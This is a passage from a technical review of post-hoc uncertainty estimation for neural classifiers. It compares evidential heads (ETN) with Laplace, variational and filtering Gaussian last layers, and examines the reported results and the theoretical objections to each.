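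The conversion changes the probabilities. Softmax gives the top class 0.94, whereas ETN stays below 0.8 for these logits however large $A$ is. A network that was well calibrated before the conversion may therefore be badly calibrated afterwards. Using an exponential instead of softplus would have kept ETN closer to softmax, but Chun and colleagues rejected it because it makes training unstable. A logit of 20, for example, would become 485 million.

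ETN learns $b$ during training, and a separate $b$ for each class could change the prediction. With $A = 1$ and $b$ values of 1, 4 and 1, the second class would get 5.31 and the first 5.02. According to their supplement, Chun and colleagues prevent this by using the same $b$ for every class "to strictly preserve accuracy". They also tried a separate scale for each class and a full matrix of scales, both with a separate $b$ for each class, but these versions often lost accuracy.

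The training loss compares ETN's Dirichlet with a target Dirichlet whose parameters are 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. A penalty keeps the distribution of $A$ close to a prior. For CIFAR-10, the prior peaks at 10 with a variance of 5, which puts most values between 6 and 15. It peaks at 5 for ImageNet and at 100 for language models. Chun and colleagues chose peaks above 1 because networks trained with an evidential loss from the start tend to have a wider gap between the top logit and the rest.

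### Accuracy after adaptation

The adaptation sets were small. For CIFAR-10, Chun and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on 95% of the training images and kept the other 5% (2,500 images) for ETN and the methods compared with it. For ImageNet, they downloaded a trained ResNet-50, used 20% of the validation set (10,000 images, about ten per class) for adaptation, and tested on the remaining 40,000.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: RACE, which tests reading comprehension, and OBQA, which covers elementary science. They trained the model on each set's training questions, then used the validation questions for adaptation. They used only the logits of the answer letters.

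In the table, the first number is accuracy in percent, and the second is the AUPR for using maximum probability to separate correct from wrong predictions. IB-EDL is an evidential method that limits how much information the network passes to its output. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the trained weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | RACE | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, cross-entropy | 88.0 / 97.7 | 46.0 / 79.0 | 89.5 / 97.1 | 87.1 / 96.9 |
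| Fine-tuning, evidential loss | 86.8 / 97.9 | 33.0 / 57.0 | 84.9 / 91.7 | 80.3 / 85.6 |
| IB-EDL | 88.7 / 97.9 | 23.5 / 70.0 | 86.0 / 96.2 | 81.6 / 94.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.7 / 98.9 | 27.0 / 38.6 | 85.8 / 96.7 | 83.5 / 94.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.1 / 95.7 | 41.1 / 75.3 | 89.7 / 96.9 | 86.4 / 97.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 89.1 / 98.7 | 69.8 / 0.1 | 88.7 / 65.0 | 86.1 / 51.3 |
| Dirichlet meta-model | 87.1 / 98.5 | 2.5 / 20.3 | 89.1 / 96.8 | 87.2 / 95.3 |
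| ETN | 90.7 / 99.0 | 79.6 / 88.0 | 89.7 / 97.6 | 88.8 / 97.2 |

On ImageNet, ETN was 33.6 percentage points more accurate than full fine-tuning with cross-entropy. But fine-tuning started from the same pretrained network, and leaving that network unchanged would have kept its 79.6% accuracy. Fine-tuning lost accuracy because Chun and colleagues updated every weight for 50 epochs on ten images per class, at a learning rate of 0.001, and then kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those same images, which favours checkpoints that have memorised them. Testing on even a small held-out part of the adaptation set would have revealed the drop in accuracy early.

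Other baselines look wrong too. Averaging several networks normally helps, yet the ensemble of three scored 19 points below the single fine-tuned network. In the supplement, DUQ reached 0.09% on ImageNet, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The meta-model's failure is easier to believe, because it had to learn a thousand classes from ten examples each. It stayed at 2.5% even after Chun and colleagues tried different batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

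The results are closer on RACE, where fine-tuning meant five epochs of LoRA. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy came within 0.2 points of ETN. The evidential loss lowered accuracy to 84.9% under the same conditions, so it does seem harder to fine-tune with.

### Ranking the correct predictions

AUPR for confidence treats correct predictions as the positive class, so a random ranking has an AUPR equal to the accuracy. ETN's 88.0 on ImageNet is therefore only 8.4 points above its random baseline of 79.6, while the fine-tuned network's 79.0 is 33 points above its baseline of 46.0.

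AUROC does not depend on the proportion of correct predictions, and the order reverses under it, with ETN at 69.3 and fine-tuning with cross-entropy at 80.3. Fine-tuning also leads on RACE, by 87.6 to 85.0. ETN comes first on CIFAR-10 (91.8, against 90.8 for the ensemble) and narrowly on OBQA (83.2, against 83.0 for dropout). Even these comparisons are imperfect, because each method is judged on its own mistakes, and a damaged network's mistakes may be easier to spot.

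Some of the Laplace figures cannot be right. With 69.8% of predictions correct, the lowest possible AUPR is about 48, which occurs when every mistake is ranked above every correct prediction, so the reported 0.1 is impossible. The reported figures for RACE and OBQA, 65.0 and 51.3, are also below their lowest possible values of about 72 and 68.

The tables also lack a row for the unmodified network. Its accuracy must equal ETN's, but the tables don't show how well its softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, would have ranked the same predictions. The closest substitutes are static scaling, which uses one multiplier for all inputs, and AdaTS, which predicts one for each input. Both also keep the order of the classes. On ImageNet, maximum probability separated correct from incorrect predictions slightly better for both methods than for ETN.

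Chun and colleagues report no ECE, NLL or Brier score, so ETN's calibration is unknown. ETN could assign a top probability of 0.56 to predictions that are right 94% of the time without lowering its AUPR or AUROC.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For this test, Chun and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positive class. The top row gives the AUPR that a random ranking would then get on the image tests, calculated from the dataset sizes. ImageNet-A contains photos that classifiers tend to get wrong, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions. The unfamiliar questions for Llama come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Each pair gives the AUPR when inputs are ranked by maximum probability, then by mutual information.

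| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet vs ImageNet-A | ImageNet vs Sketch | ImageNet vs ImageNet-R | RACE vs MMLU | OBQA vs MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28 | 50 | 84 | 44 | 57 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, cross-entropy | 73.3 / – | 79.1 / – | 92.5 / – | 64.2 / – | 73.1 / – | 96.0 / – | 89.8 / – |
| Fine-tuning, evidential loss | 75.9 / 76.4 | 83.8 / 84.6 | 92.4 / 90.5 | 64.7 / 65.7 | 73.5 / 76.5 | 91.2 / 87.7 | 79.9 / 70.2 |
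| IB-EDL | 62.4 / 61.7 | 79.0 / 78.9 | 87.7 / 84.3 | 51.8 / 43.3 | 64.4 / 56.9 | 94.5 / 86.0 | 89.7 / 68.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.7 / 26.7 | 85.8 / 48.7 | 85.0 / 84.2 | 31.7 / 42.7 | 58.9 / 42.4 | 94.3 / 91.4 | 87.1 / 83.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.4 / 72.4 | 74.1 / 78.1 | 91.8 / 83.8 | 58.9 / 42.4 | 72.8 / 56.8 | 96.6 / 96.3 | 89.0 / 82.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 77.2 / 75.7 | 85.0 / 84.6 | 95.1 / 96.4 | 71.4 / 78.3 | 80.0 / 84.1 | 25.2 / 27.2 | 24.7 / 24.6 |
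| Dirichlet meta-model | 81.3 / 75.4 | 82.7 / 81.6 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 42.4 / 42.5 | 56.5 / 56.6 | 93.1 / 92.1 | 85.1 / 81.6 |
| ETN | 85.2 / 85.2 | 86.7 / 86.5 | 95.8 / 94.0 | 74.9 / 68.0 | 83.7 / 79.4 | 96.8 / 94.5 | 91.7 / 89.8 |

ETN performs best on both CIFAR-10 tests and both language tests. On all three ImageNet tests, the Laplace approximation with mutual information outperforms ETN with either uncertainty measure. It also has higher AUROC. Laplace's accuracy is ten points lower, but a user could keep the original network's prediction and take only the uncertainty from Laplace. On RACE, dropout beats ETN by 96.3 to 94.5 when both use mutual information.

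Dropout's mutual information is no better than random on any of the ImageNet tests, likely because the standard ResNet-50 has no dropout layers, so repeated passes would all give the same answer. The ensemble's mutual information is also no better than random on the image tests, which is implausible for networks that really differ. Its ImageNet-R figures are probably a copying mistake, because they match dropout's for the sketches down to the error margins.

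For ETN, maximum probability, which ignores the spread of the Dirichlet, matched or beat mutual information in every column, with a lead of almost 7 points on the sketches. Differential entropy scored within about a point of mutual information. The concentration was also worse than maximum probability at separating correct from wrong predictions on all four datasets. ETN's benefit seems to come mostly from reshaping the class probabilities, with the concentration adding little.

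Scaling each input separately doesn't fully explain ETN's advantage either. With mutual information on ImageNet, AdaTS trailed ETN by 25.5% and static scaling trailed it by 21.5%, even though only AdaTS adapts to each input. Older detectors are competitive on images. ODIN, which softens the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, averaged 86.4 on CIFAR-10 against ETN's 85.9, and a distance measured in feature space averaged 87.5 on ImageNet against ETN's 84.8. ETN was far ahead of both on the language tests.

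### The objection to evidential losses

Critics of evidential deep learning argue that the spread of the learned Dirichlet does not measure lack of knowledge, even when it detects unfamiliar inputs well. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that evidential losses reward a model for expressing more or less confidence than it should have. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the argument, finding that no loss seems to do for a distribution over class probabilities what a proper scoring rule does for the probabilities themselves. Each training example supplies a label, which doesn't indicate how unsure the model should be.

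Testing such a model requires knowing what its spread should be. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) define this as how much the predictions for one input vary across ordinary classifiers, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. They did this 100 times on a simulated problem with two classes and one input variable, using sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The 95% bands of the evidential models differed substantially from the retraining bands, especially where there were no training data. Six settings of the penalty weight, from 0 to 0.5, made little difference.

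According to Jürgens and colleagues, the penalty that keeps the concentration finite creates, as a side effect, an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. Its size depends on a weight the engineer chose.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues, whose group also developed the Dirichlet meta-model, later sharpened this criticism in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They proved that a wide class of these losses pulls the model towards a fixed Dirichlet, with parameters $1 + p_c/\lambda$ in the usual case. As in the meta-model, these parameters depend on the label probabilities $p_c$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$, but do not depend on the number of training examples. When the researchers trained on larger and larger subsets of an image dataset, accuracy rose while the average mutual information barely changed.

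Suppose the labels for some photo are as random as a fair coin. The true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, and with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty should be zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the ideal Dirichlet is (6, 6), which gives 0.94 bits of aleatoric and 0.06 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it is (501, 501), and the epistemic part is 80 times smaller, although nobody has learned anything more about the photo. (The 2024 paper also points out an error in the proofs of *Pitfalls*, but it reaches a similar conclusion by another route.)

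ETN measures the divergence from its target in the opposite direction, so the formula does not apply to it exactly. Its ideal Dirichlet still depends on the label probabilities and the target value of 10,000, and not on the amount of data. It also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Ignoring the prior on $A$, the ideal concentration in a two-class problem is 10,001 for a photo that is always labeled "cat", and about 0.2 for one labeled "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. A low concentration can therefore mean that a photo is ambiguous, even if the training data includes many photos like it.

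Good detection results do not refute any of this, because detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues suggest using evidential models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a smaller $\lambda$ always improved detection, even though it made the reported uncertainty on familiar data arbitrarily small. ETN also shares a weakness with the meta-model, because its loss does not encourage a smaller scale on unfamiliar inputs. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, make this complaint about post-hoc methods in general, arguing that they either inherit misplaced confidence or "merely reshape predictions".

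### What the defenders reply

In their supplement, Chun and colleagues concede that the benefits of ETN are "largely empirical rather than theoretical", and add that a single multiplier may work so well because of limitations in the evidential losses. They defend the method by pointing to its consistent improvements across datasets and architectures, which they say are what practical use requires. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies an evidential loss to search-engine clicks, similarly treats the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty. Such a proxy is reasonable for choosing which predictions a person should check first, but it is not enough for decisions that depend on the size of the uncertainty, such as whether to collect more data.

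Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to repair the method by replacing the Dirichlet with a more general distribution that can have several peaks. They trained it on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the data grew, but the standard method's did not. This answers one of the criticisms, though the estimates could still be far too large or too small at every training set size. They acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation. They also trained the whole network, so the result may not hold for a head on frozen features.

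Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method by changing what it claims to measure. They interpret the spread as "distributional" uncertainty, which concerns the class probabilities for one input, and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. An evidential model uses a single set of weights, so it does not capture epistemic uncertainty in this sense. They also show that for a large concentration $S$ and $K$ classes, mutual information is close to $(K-1)/(2S)$ nats. For the earlier example (20, 10, 10), this is 0.036 bits, and the exact value is 0.035. At large $S$, mutual information is therefore little more than a rescaled inverse of the concentration, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not fall to zero even with unlimited data.

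As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several models on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential model so that its Dirichlet reproduces the spread of their predictions. The evidential model's uncertainty did fall as the data grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and mistakes. However, all the other models must be trained first. With a frozen backbone, this would mean training only several heads, but the spread of their predictions would leave out any uncertainty about the features.

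## Gaussian distributions over the last layer's weights

A single Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights can serve much the same purpose as training several heads on the same frozen features and seeing where they disagree. Each set of weights drawn from the Gaussian is one plausible head, and the spread of these heads' predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. The Gaussian is narrow in directions that the training features cover well and wide in directions they rarely cover. A Dirichlet head's spread has no such built-in link to the training data.

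The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to an already trained head, while variational methods train the Gaussian directly. On ordinary test images, Laplace has usually raised detection AUROC by two points or less, and on CIFAR-100 it made predictions badly underconfident. A variational filter from October 2026 did better on features from a large modern backbone, although its higher accuracy was unrelated to uncertainty.

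### From uncertain weights to uncertain logits

Append a constant 1 to the feature vector $z$, so that the bias becomes one more weight. If the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the logit $w_k^\top z$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and is therefore Gaussian too:

$$\ell_k \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_k^\top z,\; z^\top \Sigma_k z\bigr).$$

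The mean is the logit that an ordinary head with weights $\mu_k$ would give. The variance is the feature vector times the weight covariance times the feature vector, so it is large when an image strongly activates features whose weights are uncertain.

With two classes, a single logit is enough, and the sigmoid $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using a fur feature and a snow feature, with no bias, and both weights have a mean of 0.8. Many training photos activated the fur feature, so its weight has a variance of only 0.04, but hardly any activated the snow feature, so its weight has a variance of 1. If one photo activates only fur and another activates only snow, both at a strength of 5, then both have a mean logit of 4, but the logit's variance is 25 × 0.04 = 1 for the fur photo and 25 × 1 = 25 for the snow photo.

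The predicted probability is the average of $\sigma(\ell)$ over the Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid closely resembles the probit function, the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable, for which one exists. For a logit with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the resulting approximation is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

| Photo | Mean logit | Variance | Divisor | Probability of "cat" |
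|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with an ordinary head | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Fur only | 4 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Snow only | 4 | 25 | 3.29 | 0.77 |

The divisor acts like a temperature that differs from image to image. It is always positive, so it never changes a two-class prediction. For more classes, *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) divides each logit by its own divisor before applying softmax, which can change the order of the classes. For example, a logit of 2 with a variance of 10 shrinks to 0.90, below a logit of 1.5 with no variance. If all classes share one covariance matrix, they also share the divisor, and the order stays the same.

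This variance covers only uncertainty about the head, so it cannot reveal feature collapse.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl. If the bowl is steep in some direction, even a small change to the weights fits the data noticeably worse, so the data determine the weights well in that direction. If it is flat, many values fit almost equally well. The Laplace approximation turns this curvature into a Gaussian in four steps:

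1. Take the trained weights as the mean.
2. Run the training images through the frozen backbone once and add up the curvature of the loss.
3. Add the inverse of a prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ and invert the result, which gives the covariance.
4. For each new image, compute the logit variance and soften the prediction.

For two classes, with $p_n$ the predicted probability for training image $n$, the covariance is

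$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_n p_n(1 - p_n)\, z_n z_n^\top + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a feature has the value 1 in each of 100 training photos, the predicted probability for each photo is 0.9, and the weight's prior variance is 1. The curvature is then 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9, the prior adds 1, and the weight's variance is 1/10 = 0.1. If no training photo activates the feature, the variance stays at 1. With the same 100 photos but predicted probabilities of 0.999, the curvature is only about 0.1 and the variance is about 0.91. The prior variance therefore largely determines the weight's variance when a network has nearly memorised its training set.

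In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that raising the prior variance lowers confidence on every input, and that the original confidence returns as the variance approaches zero. A large variance protects against overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs but makes the model underconfident on familiar ones. They argue that tuning the variance on familiar validation images is not enough, because those images carry no information about inputs far from the data. They therefore chose a value that also gave high-entropy predictions on images of random noise.

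With many classes, the size of the covariance matrix becomes a problem. A head with 640 features and 100 classes has 64,000 weights, so a full covariance matrix has about 4.1 billion entries. Kronecker factorisation, a common remedy, approximates it by combining a 640-by-640 matrix for the features with a 100-by-100 matrix for the classes, which together have about 420,000 entries.

### Confidence far from the training data

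Kristiadi and colleagues start from a theorem by Hein and others about ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. When almost any input to such a network is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's softmax confidence approaches 1. This happens because the network is piecewise linear, so once the multiplier is large enough, the logits grow linearly with it.

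With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the standard deviation of the logit grows in the same proportion as its mean. The softened logit then levels off instead of growing without limit, and the confidence far from the data is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

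In the cat and dog example, confidence approaches 0.78 as the snow activation grows and 0.998 as the fur activation grows. The bound for all directions is 0.9999. The theorem therefore rules out complete certainty in the limit but not very high confidence. Its proof assumes two classes, a ReLU backbone and the probit approximation. It also concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, a limit that real photos don't reach. Eschenhagen and colleagues later extended the analysis to more classes.

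Kristiadi and colleagues tested the result on the two CIFAR-10 classes that a network confused most, using random noise images multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. Mean confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the original network and 50.6% with the Laplace head. The AUROC for detecting the noise rose from 11.3 to 99.5. However, the test was not independent, because they had also used noise images to choose the prior variance. The Laplace head also lowered mean confidence on photos from the two classes, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

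The results with more than two classes were less consistent. For noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace had an AUROC of 100.0 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data but only 9.6 with MNIST. In the MNIST test, its mean confidence on the noise was 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers had an AUROC of 97.3 on the same test. So a Gaussian over the last layer alone does not always fix overconfidence, even on the extreme inputs that motivated the theorem.

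### How much Laplace helps on ordinary images

On ordinary unfamiliar images, the gains were smaller. In the same experiments, last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 95.8 to 96.4, and for telling CIFAR-100 from SVHN from 78.8 to 80.4. For CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussian took only 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the original network. The Kronecker-factored version over all layers took 151 seconds for the same predictions.

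*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library that made the Laplace approximation easy to use. After comparing many variants, they recommended a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over the last layer as the default for pretrained networks. A Gaussian over only the last layer usually gave better results than one over all layers, because the all-layer version tended to underfit. They tuned the prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. This requires no validation data.

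The default Laplace head detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the original networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged over several unfamiliar datasets was 92.2, compared with 92.1 for the original networks and 94.0 for deep ensembles. For networks trained on MNIST, the corresponding scores were 96.2, 96.5 and 97.5. On the CIFAR-10 tests, mean confidence on unfamiliar images fell from 76.1% to 69.0%, but the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images hardly changed. But the head did improve calibration. On five datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, such as tissue images from different hospitals, it was much better calibrated than the original network and about as well calibrated as the network with temperature scaling.

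Eschenhagen and colleagues measured somewhat larger gains and also tested what a Gaussian around a single head leaves out. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they compared one network, one network with a Laplace head, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and an ensemble with a Laplace head on every network. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Method | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
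| One network | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| One network with Laplace | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| Ensemble with Laplace | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

The ensemble beat the single Laplace head on all three datasets, presumably because its members have different features, so it also reflects uncertainty about the backbone. Adding Laplace heads to the ensemble improved results further, but anyone with only one pretrained backbone would have to train the other ensemble members first.

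### Training the Gaussian on frozen features

A Laplace Gaussian is always centred on weights that ordinary training has already chosen. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead learn the mean and covariance together by gradient descent. One of their versions first trains the backbone in the usual way, then freezes it and trains only the Gaussian. For $T$ training images with labels $y_t$, and leaving out an optional noise term, it maximises

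$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Bigl(\mu_{y_t}^\top z_t - \ln \sum_k e^{\,\mu_k^\top z_t + \frac{1}{2} z_t^\top \Sigma_k z_t}\Bigr) - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

where $q$ is the Gaussian over the weights. Without the variances, the first part is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The variances enlarge the sum over classes, so training pushes them down wherever there are data. The KL term pulls the Gaussian back towards the prior and stops the variances from vanishing. As $T$ grows, this term counts for less against each image, and the Gaussian can become narrower.

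This objective needs no random sampling, but it penalises variance too heavily. For two classes with logits of 4 and 0, where the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.02. If each logit has an independent variance of 1, the true average cross-entropy is about 0.04, but the objective gives 0.52. The trained variances may therefore be too small.

Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 640 features. ECE, accuracy and AUROC are in percent, and the unfamiliar images come from SVHN.

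| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8 | 2.8 | 0.183 | 94.6 | 80.4 | 10.7 | 0.941 | 79.9 |
| Laplace, frozen features | 96.3 | 1.0 | 0.133 | 96.5 | 80.4 | 21.0 | 1.048 | 83.4 |
| Variational, frozen features | 96.4 | 2.4 | 0.176 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 6.3 | 0.831 | 84.3 |
| Variational, backbone trained too | 96.4 | 2.2 | 0.160 | 96.9 | 80.7 | 4.0 | 0.913 | 84.9 |
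| Deep ensemble | 96.4 | 1.1 | 0.124 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 4.1 | 0.674 | 81.2 |

Freezing the features did not reduce accuracy, and its effect on the other measures was mixed. On CIFAR-10, training the backbone together with the variational layer gave better NLL and detection. On CIFAR-100, the frozen version had better NLL but worse ECE. These backbones had already learned the same task, so the comparison does not show how well a variational layer works on features learned for a different task. The table also omits temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the ordinary network's calibration error.

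Laplace was the best calibrated of the single networks on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, using heads on frozen features from the same kind of network. Their Laplace head had an ECE of 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.3% on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 81.7%, so overconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE above 18.3%, the share of wrong predictions. The head must have been underconfident on many images, as one would expect if the prior variance was too large.

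The variational layer also works on language features. Harrison and colleagues trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative using frozen features from the language model OPT-175B. With small training sets, the layer's NLL and ECE were clearly lower than those of an ordinary small network on the same features.

### A filter with a closed-form update

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins et al., 2026) trains the head without gradient descent. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For every image and class, the model assumes a hidden number equal to the score $w_k^\top z$ plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the answer is "yes" if that number is positive. If the hidden numbers were known, finding the weights would be ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. The update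 therefore alternates between estimating the hidden numbers from the current weights and solving the regression for the weights.

It first estimates the hidden numbers from the current scores. For a score $a$, with $\phi$ the density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the estimate is

$$a + \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)} \text{ for the correct class}, \qquad a - \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(-a)} \text{ for every other class}.$$

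It then fits the weights to these estimates. With the features of a batch of images as the rows of a matrix $Z$, the estimates for class $k$ in a vector $h_k$, and a prior with mean $\mu_k^0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the result is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + Z^\top Z, \qquad \mu_k = \Sigma\,\bigl(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_k^0 + Z^\top h_k\bigr).$$

Suppose there is one feature with a value of 1, one image of the correct class, and a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The initial score is 0, so the estimated hidden number is 0.80. The inverse variance is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a weight of 0.80/2 = 0.40. Repeating the two calculations raises the weight to 0.48, then 0.50, until it settles at 0.51 with a variance of 0.5. Marković and colleagues speed this up by also correcting the overall scale of the scores in each round.

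The labels do not appear in the formula for $\Sigma$, so all classes share one covariance matrix. For a new image, every score is divided by the same number,

$$s(z) = \sqrt{1 + z^\top(\Sigma + qI)z},$$

where $q$ is the process noise explained below. The predicted class therefore depends only on the mean weights, and $s(z)$ affects only the confidence. Temperature scaling corresponds to using the same $s$ for every image.

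### Why the filter adds process noise

The filter goes through the training set in batches, and the Gaussian from one batch becomes the prior for the next. Before each batch, the filter adds a small variance $q$, the process noise, to the Gaussian in every direction. Kalman filters used to track moving objects do the same to allow for movement between observations. The best weights move only when the backbone is also training, but process noise is still useful with frozen features.

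Consider a single direction in which every batch adds $\lambda$ to the inverse variance. Without process noise, a variance that starts at 1 falls to $1/(1 + m\lambda)$ after $m$ batches. With $\lambda = 1$, that is about 0.001 after 1,000 batches and 0.00003 after 30,000. With process noise, each batch removes about $\lambda\Sigma^2$ from a small variance $\Sigma$, and the noise puts $q$ back. The two balance at

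$$\Sigma^* \approx \sqrt{q/\lambda}.$$

For $q = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 1$, the variance levels off near 0.01, and the mean then depends mainly on the last hundred or so batches.

Process noise matters on frozen features because the filter goes through the same images many times. In the five-task experiment below, a full run made between 411 and 10,000 passes over the data, depending on the task. The filter treats the images as new evidence on every pass, so without process noise the variance would become as small as if the training set were hundreds or thousands of times larger.

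The remedy shares a drawback with evidential losses. On familiar data, the final variance depends on a setting the engineer tunes, and more images of the same kind would not lower it unless the tuning changed. But unlike the Dirichlet heads, the filter has a mechanism that raises uncertainty away from the data. In a direction that no training feature reaches, $\lambda$ is zero, and the variance grows by $q$ with every batch.

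### Results on frozen DINOv3 features

Marković and colleagues tested the filter on DINOv3, a family of image networks that learned their features without labels. They used the Small (384 features), Base (768), Large (1,024) and Huge (1,280) models. Huge has 29 times as many parameters as Small. They tested the models on five tasks, which were recognising pet breeds (Oxford Pets), dishes (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102), car models (Stanford Cars) and textures (DTD). The training sets had 1,000 to 75,800 images and 37 to 196 classes.

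They compared the filter with a linear probe plus temperature scaling and with a variational last layer. All three used the same stored features and trained for 30,000 steps, with ten runs for each setting. They chose the settings for each method and task with an automatic search of roughly 100 trials.

On the Huge backbone, the filter had the highest accuracy and the lowest NLL on all five tasks. The largest margin was on Stanford Cars, where its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 88.4% for the temperature-scaled probe and 88.2% for the variational layer. On Oxford Pets it was 1.7 points more accurate than either. The variational layer did not have a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled probe on any of the five tasks, possibly because on three of them the search set the weight of the layer's KL term close to the lowest value allowed, which left little to keep the variances from shrinking.

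On Small, the filter had the lowest NLL on only two tasks, Flowers-102 and Stanford Cars. These are some of the NLL values for both sizes.

| Backbone and task | Temperature-scaled probe | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Huge, Stanford Cars | 0.372 | 0.257 |
| Huge, Oxford Pets | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| Small, Oxford Pets | 0.437 | 0.464 |
| Small, Food-101 | 0.387 | 0.408 |
| Small, DTD | 0.595 | 0.622 |

The filter had a higher NLL than the temperature-scaled probe on three tasks with Small, three with Base, two with Large and none with Huge. The filter's apparent advantage with larger backbones may partly reflect the tuning, because the researchers tuned all three methods only on Huge and reused those settings for the smaller sizes. The best process noise could well differ between backbones.

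The gains in accuracy must come from better mean weights rather than the uncertainty estimate, because $s(z)$ never changes the predicted class. Part of the difference may arise because the closed-form update accounts for correlations between features, whereas AdamW, the optimiser used for the other heads, adjusts the step for each weight separately. The baseline may also have been somewhat weak on Stanford Cars, where the learning rate selected for the linear probe was 0.00101, almost at the search's lower limit of 0.001. However, the variational layer's learning rate was well inside its range, and its accuracy was almost the same as the linear probe's.

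For detection, Marković and colleagues trained the heads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 features from Huge and used maximum probability as the score. They report the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Temperature-scaled probe | Variational layer | Filter | Reduction against the better baseline |
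|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 3.2 times |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.6 times |
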